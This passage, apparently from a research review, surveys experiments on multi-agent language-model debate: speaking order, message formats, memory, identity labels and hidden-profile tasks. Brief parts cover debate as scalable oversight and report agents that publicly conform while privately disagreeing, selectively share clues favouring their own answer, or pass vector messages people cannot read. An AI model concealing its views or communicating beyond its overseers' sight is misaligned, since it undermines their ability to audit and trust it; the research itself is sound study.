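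Putting them at the end helped most. With Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on logical deduction rose from 41.2% in ordinary debate to 64.0%, and accuracy on a geometric shapes task rose from 25.2% to 48.0%. Stronger models generally gained less. GPT-4o-mini went from 87.2% to 90.4% on logical deduction, and the larger qwen-plus stayed at 94.0%.

Wrong answers also had more influence when they came later. In another test, the agents read up to 40 right and 40 wrong solutions to the same question. Adding about 20 wrong solutions after 40 right ones was enough to change accuracy by 50%. This test used only a few questions and two small models, but it shows that later answers have an advantage because of their position, whether or not they are right.

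Since the correct answers aren't known in practice, Zhang and colleagues propose having the agent whose answer agrees with the most others speak last, which gives the majority the best position. The largest gain was on geometric shapes with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where accuracy rose from 65.2% to 74.8%. The independent vote already scored 74.0% there, so most of the gain was recovered accuracy that the debate had lost.

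### Why both results can hold

One experiment favours the agent that speaks first and the other the message that comes last, but these results don't necessarily conflict, because the order changes different things in each. In the simultaneous experiment, all the answers exist before the program arranges them, so moving an answer changes only where it appears. In a sequential debate, moving an agent changes what it reads before it writes, and therefore what it writes. Xu and colleagues draw the same distinction.

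Suppose, using invented figures, that a strong agent always states its own answer when it speaks first, and the group adopts that answer 60% of the time. When the agent speaks last, it abandons its answer before stating it in 40% of debates. In the other 60%, its answer has the most favourable position in the next prompt, and the group adopts it 80% of the time. The group therefore adopts the agent's answer in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of debates when it speaks last, fewer than when it speaks first, even though later messages carry more weight. The debate about machine keys shows how an agent can abandon an answer before speaking position can help it.

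A direct test would be to run a sequential debate and shuffle the earlier messages in each prompt. If the first speaker kept its advantage, the advantage would come from how the discussion developed, not from the order of messages in the prompt.

### Effects that fade or favour later speakers

The first speaker's influence can fade during a debate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent discuss political questions in all six possible orders. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds and closing statements, and another language model scored the attitude to the question in every message. Order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All the agents leaned further right at first when the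 Republican opened, and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened.

These agents had assigned views to defend, so they had a reason not to give in to the first speaker. In Xu and colleagues' debates, agents could settle on one answer and stop arguing, which would preserve an early advantage. The closing statements are also an imperfect test of whether the effect of speaking order had disappeared, because Bandaru and colleagues found that announcing the end of the debate changed the agents' attitudes, especially the Republican agent's. This change may have hidden remaining differences between the orders.

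Speaking later can even be an advantage when agents need to learn what the others want. In *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026), three agents planned a day trip by proposing itineraries and voting on them. Each meeting ran three times with a different speaking order, so that no personality always spoke first. When the agents' preferences partly or wholly conflicted, groups accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than those from the first. Speaking position made no significant difference when preferences matched.

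Kikuta suggests that later speakers could use the earlier proposals and votes to find a plan the others would accept. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others what they wanted. Reading before speaking helps here because the agents have different information about what would satisfy them. In a multiple-choice debate, all the agents have the same question, and an agent that reads a weaker agent's answer first may only copy its mistake.

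### Two debaters before a judge

In the other kind of AI debate, two agents argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) notes that when debaters take turns, the second can rebut the first's final argument, but the first cannot reply. Simultaneous turns prevent this because neither debater sees the other's final argument before writing its own.

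*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) proves that speaking last can give a debater a calculable advantage in a simplified mathematical model of debate. If both debaters argue as well as possible, and both their answers lie in the range over which the final argument can move the judge, the second debater gains an advantage equal to the distance between the answers. With answers of 0.4 and 0.6, the advantage is 0.2. The paper suggests reversing the order as a practical test. If the debaters' scores change a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

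Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it is better to speak first or second. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that sequential debate favours the second debater. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the 72 debates without a deliberately introduced bias (75% versus 32%).

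*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) separates the effect of reading order from the effect of having the last word. The debaters wrote simultaneously, and the judges saw each debate in two versions, one with the correct argument first and one with it second. The table gives the percentage accuracy of open models as judges in one of the settings.

| Judge | Before the debate | Correct argument first | Correct argument second | Average of the two orders |
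|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81.5 | 89.6 | 58.6 | 74.1 |
| Llama | 81.0 | 86.5 | 53.5 | 70.0 |
| Gemma | 77.0 | 94.8 | 29.3 | 62.1 |

On average, debate made the judges worse, but testing only the first arrangement would suggest that it helps all three. The judges favoured the earlier text, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found with agents revising their own answers. A designer therefore can't assume that language models generally favour what they read first or last, and has to measure the bias of the particular model in the particular format.

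### What random order can cure

Motger and colleagues list random turn-taking as a way to reduce ordering bias and keep one agent from dominating. Over many questions, it gives every agent the same chance of each position. It also makes comparisons between models fairer, because no model gains influence by always speaking first.

Even when the speaking order is random, one agent still speaks first in each debate. Choosing between the two orders in Xu and colleagues' experiment by coin toss would give an average accuracy of 67.6%, below the 68.8% for groups that always put the strong agent first. Random order also lost whatever made the fixed order better on the hospital task. It doesn't improve the use of evidence in the prompt either. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between random and fixed arrangements.

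Shuffling the order again in later rounds can't restore independence, because by then every agent has read the others' answers. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that result for teams that drew a new speaking order in each of four rounds. More usefully, those teams also had each agent answer alone before the discussion. This keeps the independent vote available as a baseline and records any right answer before other agents can talk its author out of it. If the program then shows those answers to all the agents, in a different order for each, no answer has the best position in every prompt.

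## Experiments on what messages contain

The message format determines how much of each reply other agents receive, even when the network and speaking order stay fixed. In the train-journey example, agent A correctly worked out that a train leaving at 9:40 and arriving at 13:05 takes 205 minutes. The table shows what agent B might read in five formats.

| Format | What B reads | What B can't tell |
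|---|---|---|
| Full text | "9:40 to 12:40 is 180 minutes, plus 25 more, so 205" | How sure A is |
| Bare answer | "205" | Whether A's working is sound |
| Summary of all replies | "Two agents answer 245, one 205 and one 275" | How each agent got there |
| Answer with confidence | "205, confidence 8 out of 10" | Why A is confident |
| Vectors | Lists of numbers that blend the words A considered | Exactly which words went into each blend |

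### Working, bare answers and summaries

An agent that sees only the other agents' answers can count them but can't check the reasoning behind them. If the agents are equally reliable, a vote can combine those answers just as well. Seeing the working lets an agent find a mistake or recognise a sound derivation, but it also lets the agent copy mistakes. In the concert-audience debate that Du and colleagues printed, an agent abandoned the right answer after repeating another agent's faulty calculation, which it couldn't have repeated if it had seen only the answer, 38.4.

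Bare answers also use far fewer tokens. If each takes 5 tokens, eight fully connected agents read 8 × 7 × 5 = 280 tokens of messages in a round, compared with 16,800 when each message is 300 tokens long. An experimenter could test whether the working justifies the extra tokens by giving two groups the same first answers and removing the working from everything one group reads.

Agents don't necessarily use the reasoning they receive. When Zhu and colleagues trained agents to revise their answers, the agents began to ignore one another's reasoning and write only a final answer. So the researchers rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think", which encourages agents to mention one another's arguments but doesn't ensure that they check them.

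A summary shortens the reading, but whoever writes it decides which arguments to keep. In the ChatEval experiment, adding a summariser to simultaneous debate made no difference to accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' fact-checking task, agents did better when they kept their own summaries as well as the last round. But those summaries were added to the full text, so the experiment tested the effect of a longer memory rather than shorter messages.

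### Filtering and correcting messages

Repetition can mislead agents even if each message is harmless alone. Estornell and Liu's *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024) uses much the same model as Hu and colleagues, in which every reply counts as separate evidence. Suppose an argument is 1.5 times as likely under a mistaken understanding as under the right one. Six copies multiply the odds in favour of the mistake by 1.5⁶, or about 11, and ten copies by about 58. In the model, enough copies outweigh all the other replies and the question itself.

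In one experiment, researchers showed agents eleven replies and varied how many gave a chosen answer. Agents were more likely to repeat that answer when more replies gave it. Keeping only five diverse replies weakened the effect.

Their full method changes the messages between rounds in three steps.

1. Quality pruning keeps the half of all replies so far that are closest in meaning to the question.
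2. Diversity pruning selects the replies that differ most from one another, keeping as many as there are agents.
3. Misconception refutation has a language model list the errors in each remaining reply and then correct them with as few changes as possible.

The program measures similarity of meaning by converting each text into a list of numbers and calculating the distance between the lists. With six agents, the pool contains 6, 12 and then 18 replies, so quality pruning leaves 3, 6 and 9. Diversity pruning therefore removes nothing until the third time the agents read one another, which may help explain why the method's advantage usually appeared in later rounds.

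The table gives accuracy in percent after ten rounds, averaged over groups of six GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 or Mistral agents.

| Benchmark | One agent | Ordinary debate | Quality pruning only | Diversity pruning only | Refutation only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 75.8 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 77.5 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| High-school subjects (MMLU) | 61.8 | 64.0 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 65.5 | 68.0 |
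| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 52.3 | 55.3 | 51.8 | 51.5 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Arithmetic | 25.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 36.3 | 44.0 | 44.5 |
| Average | 53.8 | 58.9 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 60.9 | 62.5 |

Used alone, each pruning rule beat ordinary debate in only one of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The proof that diversity pruning helps assumes that at least half the agents share a misconception. When most agents are correct, the same rule removes correct answers because they resemble one another.

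The proof for quality pruning has a gap. It shows only that the discarded replies lie at a distance of zero or more from the question, which is true of any reply. Its conclusion that the remaining replies are more often right also requires the assumption that replies closer to the question tend to be more accurate. Estornell and Liu acknowledge that their similarity measure works poorly for arithmetic, where most replies look alike.

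Refutation alone accounts for more than half of the 3.6-point gain over ordinary debate. Unlike the pruning rules, it adds new reasoning, because a model uses two extra prompts to check each reply before the other agents see it. A single agent's answer could go through the same check without debate, but the comparison includes neither that baseline nor an independent vote.

Papers on newer filters report better results. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) describes a filter that passes on replies that disagree with one another, and reports consistent gains, especially in larger groups. That is plausible, since larger groups repeat themselves more. In *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that, with the same amount of compute, existing debate methods do not beat strong single agents or methods based on agreement among independent answers. They claim that their pruning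 method is the first to beat the agreement-based methods consistently. However, they published the claim before releasing their code or debate records, which others would need to check it.

### Hiding who wrote a message

Debate prompts usually tell an agent which answer is its own and which came from a peer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested debate without these labels. Groups of five agents ran on the same model, and each agent read one peer's answer. When an agent and its peer disagreed, the researchers recorded whether the agent adopted the peer's answer or repeated its own.

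On MMLU, Qwen2.5-32B agents adopted their peer's answer more often than they repeated their own, with a gap of 0.608 between the two rates. The rates can't add up to more than 1, so agents kept their own answer in at most about 20% of disagreements. Without labels, the gap fell to 0.024. Agents also favored the peer's answer in most combinations of model and benchmark, but Mistral 7B agents tended to keep their own answers on school mathematics.

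Choi and colleagues explain the gap by adding weights to the counting model from their martingale proof. Instead of adding one for every answer, an agent adds w_own for its own previous answer and w_peer for its peer's. The gap between the two rates is then

[(a_peer − a_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / S,

where a_peer and a_own are the counts before the update and S is the total count after it. Suppose an agent starts with three counts for its own answer and two for its peer's. If both weights are 1, the gap is −1/7, so it leans towards its own answer. If the peer's answer gets a weight of 3, the gap becomes (−1 + 2)/9 = 1/9, and the agent leans towards its peer even though it began with more support for its own view.

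The experiment is good evidence that the labels caused the deference, but the gap doesn't measure whether agents chose better answers. Identical agents who can't tell which of two answers is their own should favour neither on average, so we would expect a gap near zero. Deference also need not lower accuracy in such a group. If one agent is right, the other is wrong, and each adopts the other's answer, one is still right, but they have missed a chance to correct the mistake.

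Deference can do more harm in a mixed group, where a strong agent may give way to a weaker one. Xu and colleagues improved accuracy by telling the strong agent to resist changing its answer. Making messages anonymous might also help, but it would stop agents from giving more weight to one they know to be reliable. Anonymity therefore suits identical agents better than groups with known differences in ability.

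### Stated confidence

An agent can report its confidence without revealing its identity. Zhu and colleagues had five identical agents debate for five rounds and attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer.

The training that taught agents to report confidence accurately rescaled each answer's confidence to a value w between 0 and 1. The reward was proportional to log w if the answer was right and log(1 − w) if it was wrong. An agent that is right 60% of the time but always reports 0.9 gets an average reward of 0.6 × log 0.9 + 0.4 × log 0.1 = −0.98. If it reports 0.6 instead, its average reward is −0.67. An agent's average reward is highest when it reports its true chance of being right.

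Training on randomly selected questions didn't work, because the agents were usually right and reported the maximum confidence. The researchers switched to harder questions, which the model answered correctly about half the time.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six benchmarks. A "varied start" means the program chose first answers that differed.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
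|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Varied start | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Varied start, trained to pick the best answer | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Varied start, trained to pick the best answer using confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

The last two rows are the fairest test of confidence, because both groups received training and started with varied answers. Confidence added 2.0 points with Qwen and 0.9 with Llama. On the two benchmarks left out of training, it added between 0.1 and 2.2 points. So confidence seems to help a little, but most of the improvement over ordinary debate came from the other changes.

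The proof that confidence weighting helps assumes that agents are more confident when they are right. One way to measure this is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence does no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On hard questions, the score rose after training from 0.576 to 0.754 for Qwen and from 0.644 to 0.763 for Llama. Asking an untrained model for its confidence may therefore give readers little useful information.

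Agreement among repeated independent answers tracked correctness better than the trained agents' stated confidence did, scoring 0.855 for Qwen and 0.852 for Llama. Measuring agreement takes more computation because the model has to answer several times, but groups that vote already have those answers and can use them without a debate.

Some of the calibration results need checking. The reported average squared difference between Qwen's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) is 0.046 after training. But given the reported accuracy of 57.8% and the score of 0.754, that average can't be below about 0.052. The figures may contain an error, or the researchers may have used a different definition.

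### Messages made of vectors

Ordinary text conveys little of a model's uncertainty. At each position, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. If it gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "6" a probability of 0.4, and writes "9", the reader can't see that "6" was also likely. *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called CIPHER that keeps some of this information.

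1. The model computes the probability pᵢ of every possible next token i.
2. Each token has an embedding eᵢ, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Instead of choosing one token, CIPHER computes the weighted average of all the embeddings, Σ pᵢ eᵢ.
3. The model reads this average as if it were the token it had just written, and computes the next one. It stops when the average is closest to the embedding that marks the end of a text, or when it reaches a length limit.
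4. The program puts the resulting series of vectors into the other agents' prompts.
5. After the last round, it converts each vector to the nearest token, so that people can read the final answer.

Suppose the embedding of "9" is (1, 0) and the embedding of "6" is (0, 1). The message is then (0.6, 0.4), which records that both digits were plausible. Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, but vocabularies are usually even larger, so different mixtures of tokens can produce the same average. The reader gets more information than from a single token, but not the full set of probabilities.

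Unlike ordinary debate, CIPHER requires access to the models' internals. The agents must also divide text into the same tokens. If two models use different embeddings for those tokens, the sender averages the receiver's embeddings, weighted by its own token probabilities.

Pham and colleagues report gains of 0.5% to 5.0% over debate in ordinary text. This early result comes from models that are now far behind the best available. Most of the tests used two LLaMA agents and three rounds. With LLaMA2-70B, the gain was 3.9 points on arithmetic, 3.2 on formal logic, and between 0.8 and 2.1 on the other three tasks. The arithmetic and school mathematics tests each had 200 questions, so the gains amount to about eight more correct answers in arithmetic and two in school mathematics.

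The results table lists the variation in CIPHER's scores as zero because the method makes no random choices, but a different set of 200 questions could still give a different result. The researchers tuned the temperature settings for each method, but they describe separate tuning questions only for the three larger tasks, which do not include formal logic. The gain on formal logic may therefore come partly from tuning on the test questions.

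The evidence for how the method works is better. Using weighted averages only where the model was uncertain gave nearly the same accuracy as using them everywhere, while using them only where it was confident made accuracy much worse. This suggests that the agents reading the messages benefit from seeing the alternatives. But vectors didn't help a weaker agent learn more from a stronger one than text did. When LLaMA-65B debated arithmetic with LLaMA2-70B, LLaMA-65B's accuracy rose from 35.0% to 62.5% with vectors and from 32.5% to 60.5% with text.

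The main drawback is that people can't read the exchange directly. They can convert each vector to its nearest token, but in the example this would show "9" and omit "6", which is the information CIPHER adds. The problem is probably worse when an agent runs at a high temperature, because its vectors give more weight to unlikely tokens. CIPHER often worked best when one agent ran this way, so its most effective messages may be among the hardest to audit.

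### What agents may reread

A full record of the debate keeps old mistakes visible to the agents and grows quickly. If eight agents each write 300 tokens a round, the record is 12,000 tokens long after five rounds, and important arguments can get lost among the repetitions. Showing agents only the last round avoids this, but it can also remove the reasons for rejecting a mistake. In the train-journey example, a good record would keep the objection that 245 ignores the 40 minutes, so that no agent proposes 245 again.

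Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *HEDGE*, describe a shared memory that selects what to keep.

1. A language model splits each reply into separate claims.
2. A small trained network decides whether to store each claim, hold it as a backup for up to two rounds, or leave it out.
3. The program groups stored claims by subject, and a claim can belong to several groups. A language model labels the links between claims in a group, for example where one supports or refutes another.
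4. Before writing, an agent receives up to eight claims from each of the three most relevant groups, along with the links between them.

An agent therefore reads at most 24 stored claims, however long the debate has lasted. The refutation links let the agent see an old claim together with the objection to it.

The network first learned from simulated debates. The researchers labelled a claim worth storing if it was later reused by agents, resolved a conflict, or contributed to the final answer. These are signs of usefulness, not truth, since a false claim can also contribute to a final answer. A second training stage rewarded right answers and penalised a large memory.

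The best evidence for selective memory comes from a comparison within AutoGen, an existing system for running groups of agents. ConflictQA contains questions with conflicting evidence, and HotpotQA requires agents to combine facts from different documents. The table gives accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the number of tokens stored in memory.

| Memory | ConflictQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
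| No added memory | 36.5 | 32.7 |
| HEDGE, storing every claim | 51.7 (30,600) | 37.5 (32,100) |
| HEDGE, after the first stage of training | 55.2 (22,700) | 40.6 (23,800) |
| HEDGE, after both stages | 57.8 (18,200) | 42.3 (19,600) |

Leaving claims out raised accuracy by 6.1 points on ConflictQA and 4.8 on HotpotQA, which supports the idea that a long record distracts agents. It also shortened the debates, from 8.1 rounds to 5.7 on ConflictQA. But on ConflictQA, adding the organised memory helped more than leaving claims out, since the version that stored every claim scored 15.2 points higher than AutoGen without the memory.

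Across seven benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, HEDGE averaged 62.4%, against 57.4% for the next best memory system and 51.5% for a debate system with no added memory. MAD-M², which hides memories that are likely to be wrong, averaged 52.2%. So directly screening out suspected errors helped much less than organising and selecting claims, although MAD-M² may be poor at identifying errors.

HEDGE's lead may be partly due to weak baselines. In the same experiments, GPT-5.4 alone scored only 57.1% on 500 competition mathematics problems. The much older GPT-4.1-mini scored 73.0% on mixed competition problems in the LASE experiment. The questions may differ, but the older model's higher score suggests that the prompts or the way the program read the answers lowered some scores.

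A shared memory can also undo the protection of a sparse network. In a ring, a mistake takes several rounds to reach everyone, but a false claim in the shared memory is immediately available to every agent. Abaskohi and colleagues warn that such a claim could influence later rounds or create a false consensus.

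## Experiments with information divided among agents

In a standard debate, all the agents have the same facts, so any of them might find the answer alone, and a vote can often pick it out. Some experimenters instead divide the facts so that no agent has enough to find the answer alone. A vote without discussion can't supply the answer then, so a large gain after discussion is good evidence that the agents learned from one another. The martingale theorem doesn't rule out such a gain, because the messages can carry new facts as well as answers.

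### The hidden-profile design

The best-known experiment with divided information is the hidden profile, which the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985 to study how people pool information. The facts that everyone in the group knows favour a wrong option, but the full set, including facts that only individual members know, favours the right one. Members don't know which of their facts the others lack.

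Suppose three agents are choosing a concert hall, and every advantage counts for one point. They all know that hall A is cheap and central. Hall B has better sound, more seats and step-free access, but each agent knows only one of these advantages.

| Facts available | Points for A | Points for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A's advantages and B's sound | 2 | 1 | A |
| Agent 2: A's advantages and B's seats | 2 | 1 | A |
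| Agent 3: A's advantages and B's access | 2 | 1 | A |
| All the facts | 2 | 3 | B |

If the agents vote independently, they all choose A, and so would a thousand agents with the same facts. Exchanging answers without the facts behind them would only make the agents surer of A. If agent 1 mentions the sound, agents 2 and 3 see a tie between A and B. The agents all prefer B only after all three have stated their private facts.

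Human groups often fail to do this. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons from earlier research. People are more likely to mention facts that everyone knows than facts that only they know, and they tend to share facts that support the option they already prefer. In the example, each agent's private fact supports the hall that the agent expects to reject, so the agent may not mention it.

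### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) adapted the design for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. (A different Li ran the sparse-network experiment.) Their benchmark, HiddenBench, contains 65 tasks.

In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a village. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. No agent can rule out either route from what it knows alone.

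The researchers wrote three of the tasks and adapted five from studies of people. They used GPT-4.1 to generate 200 more and kept 57. A task qualified only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own. This filter guarantees a gap between the two accuracies before discussion, but doesn't determine how much of it discussion will close.

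The agents speak in turn, see everything said so far, and write one or two sentences at a time. Their prompts don't mark which facts are private. The table shows the percentage of agents choosing the right option.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts, before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 language models | 8.2 to 21.7, depending on the model | 30.1 on average | 80.7 on average |
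| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best group | 21.7 | 67.1 | 98.1 |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |
| People, the same three tasks | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |

Discussion helped, but agents still averaged only 30.1%, which is about what they could get by guessing, since the generated tasks have at least three options. Models that did well with complete information didn't reliably do well in a group. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than with all the facts, and GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion.

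### Where the facts get lost

A group can fail because agents never state their private facts, ignore facts that others state, or agree too early. Li and colleagues varied the discussion on 18 tasks to find the cause. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| A separate agent summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
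| Agents exchange evidence, then decide | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Every agent's facts appear in its first message | 92.6 | 98.2 |

Forced disclosure nearly eliminated the failures, so these agents can combine facts once they have them. The researchers conclude that the problem is getting agents to state the facts. But summaries raised Gemini's accuracy by 54 points, which complicates this explanation because a summariser that sees only the discussion can't add unstated facts. Either the agents had already stated many of the facts and failed to use them, or reading the summaries led them to state more. Forced disclosure also happens before agents can agree too early, so its effect doesn't show whether the failures came from early agreement or missing facts.

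Merely asking agents to share information was less effective. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that they had different information raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

The exchange procedure did better by changing what each message had to contain. For two rounds, every agent states one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives a reason the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Agents can't simply agree with the previous speaker, and they don't need to know which of their facts are private.

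The scores for ordinary discussion on these 18 tasks, 3.7% and 17.3%, look too low. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored about 34% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55%. Fifteen of the 18 tasks were a random sample, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The procedure or the scoring probably differed. The exchange procedure still beats the scores on the full benchmark, but by a much smaller margin than in the table.

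Instructing one of four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

### Rounds, group size and networks

Li and colleagues also varied the length of the discussion on three tasks. GPT-4.1 groups scored 10.8% after five rounds, 20.0% after ten, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty. With uncertainties of up to 10 points and so few tasks, these scores don't establish that fifteen rounds is best.

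Larger groups tended to do worse. Accuracy was 51.4% with three agents, 32.1% with four, 18.0% with five, 28.3% with six and 2.3% with seven. However, the tasks differed between group sizes, and each size above four had only five tasks. Some decline is also expected because solving the generated tasks requires every private fact. If each agent independently states its fact 80% of the time, all the facts are stated in 51% of groups of three and 21% of groups of seven.

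HiddenBench uses a fully connected network, and a sparse one would probably make its tasks harder. In a ring of four, a fact reaches the opposite agent only if one of the two agents in between repeats it. If each independently repeats it half the time, the fact doesn't arrive in a quarter of cases. Rings performed well on ordinary benchmarks, where every agent has the whole question, but that result may not hold when every private fact matters.

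Even in a dense network, a few agents can get most of the attention. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, model groups whose members start with independent, equally noisy estimates of some quantity. They measure a group's effective size by how many equally weighted estimates would give the same accuracy as its consensus. If agents give equal attention to everyone they read, the effective size is

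(Σ dᵢ)² / Σ dᵢ²,

where dᵢ is the number of agents that agent i reads. With fifteen agents who also count their own estimates, it is 15 in a ring or a fully connected network, but only 6.6 in a star. If attention is narrow enough to concentrate on one dominant agent, the effective size stays small however many agents join.

They report the predicted changes in accuracy on modified versions of three benchmarks. But their program imposed narrow attention by showing agents only the messages of the most influential peers, so the tests measure the effect of hiding messages and don't show how widely the models would read by themselves. The theory also concerns averaging, which can't solve a hidden profile. In the concert-hall example, every agent initially prefers A, so no weighted average of their preferences favours B.

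### Agents that keep disagreement to themselves

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model agents who choose between a right and a wrong answer. If most of the answers an agent reads contradict its own, it goes along with the majority in public with probability c. It then also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability a. Agents who state their own view may reconsider when they see disagreement, and γ is the net rate at which reconsidering moves them towards the right answer. When very few agents are right, each round multiplies their number by

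1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The correct minority therefore grows if c is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, this limit is about 0.55. The minority initially grows by 27% a round if agents withhold disagreement 30% of the time, but shrinks by 28% if they withhold it 80% of the time. The minority can recover in this model only if γ is positive, which means that agents who reconsider must end up right more often than wrong.

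The researchers tested nine language models on hidden-profile tasks in which, unlike in HiddenBench, some agents had enough evidence to solve the task alone. A group could therefore succeed by listening to an informed minority. Each message contained only a recommended option and at most one private clue. To detect withheld disagreement, the researchers also asked each agent for its answer in a separate query and told it that no one would see the reply.

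The further a group's rate of withholding exceeded the model's limit, the less the group gained from discussion. Forcing agents to always go along with the majority nearly eliminated the gain. Preventing them from ever doing so helped only one of the four models in that test, GPT-4o mini. The other three, including the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private, so withheld disagreement can't explain their failures.

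Models that reason at length before answering tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that didn't. They also adopted the majority's answer more readily. Turning reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. The one-clue limit may exaggerate the selective sharing, because it forces an agent with several clues to leave some out.

### A controller that asks for evidence

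Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, add a controller that decides what a group should do after each message. The controller doesn't answer the question or supply facts.

1. Every agent gives a probability for each option.
2. The program measures how uncertain and divided the agents are, how long the discussion has become, and whether the last message added evidence or repeated earlier points. It also checks whether the agents have become confident without new evidence.
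3. The controller chooses an action. In the simplest version, fixed rules call for a challenge when agents are confident but recent evidence is weak, an explanation when they disagree, and a new fact when messages become repetitive or uninformative. Otherwise, the controller asks a quiet agent for evidence.
4. The agent whose view differs most from the group's average handles challenges and explanations. The agent that has spoken least handles requests for facts.
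5. The discussion ends under a fixed rule or at a round limit. In one version, a language model acting as controller can also call a vote.

The table gives average accuracy on HiddenBench across 15 models.

| Procedure | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No discussion | 8.3 |
| Agents speak in a fixed rotation | 28.5 |
| All the facts, no discussion | 73.1 |
| Controller with fixed rules | 84.3 |
| Language model as controller | 81.6 |
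| Language model as controller, able to call a vote | 81.5 |

The failures of ordinary discussion persist in recent models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 43.1% in a fixed rotation, 95.4% when given all the facts, and 100% with the rule-based controller.

These gains may come more from the prompts than from the controller's decisions. *Consilience* tells agents which facts only they can see and asks them to share relevant evidence. HiddenBench does neither, and the comparison groups appear to have used its procedure. All four of the controller's instructions also ask for evidence in some form, so even a poorly chosen action may lead an agent to share a missing fact. Removing any one action lowered average accuracy by at most 4.6 points, and choosing speakers by action was slightly better than rotation on one measure and slightly worse on another. Isolating the controller's contribution would require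 a comparison with a fixed rotation that uses the same prompts and requests for evidence.

Stopping early can lower the success rate on these tasks. In one test with Qwen3-8B agents, the program chose at random among actions that met its standard. Those discussions averaged 9.5 rounds and succeeded 82.75% of the time, while discussions under the fixed rules averaged 3.2 rounds and succeeded 64.5% of the time. Only one agent speaks per round, so a group of four can't hear from everyone in three rounds. In the Liverpool experiment on ordinary questions, by contrast, every agent wrote in every round, and stopping at round 3 didn't lower average accuracy.

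The program also has a statistical guarantee for its choice of action. It tries every available action, scores the resulting states of the discussion, and compares the controller's proposal with the best alternative. If new discussions resemble those used to set the threshold, the proposal's score falls short of the best alternative's by less than that threshold, with a chosen probability. The score combines measures such as uncertainty, disagreement, repetition and new evidence, but it doesn't measure correctness. Babu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover the final answer.

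The check also takes a lot of computation. With four agents and four possible actions, the program needs four trial messages and sixteen updated sets of beliefs to add one message to the discussion. The check seems to add little accuracy. For the 12 models tested both ways, the rule-based controller averaged 83.0% with the check and 82.4% without it, though the sets of tasks may have differed.

### Facilitators in human groups

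An experiment with people shows that stating more facts may not be enough. Alsobay and colleagues had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With one point for each favourable fact and minus one for each unfavourable fact, the best city, Eldoron, scored 6 across all the facts, and its closest rival, Myloria, scored 2. But in each person's own set of facts, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2.

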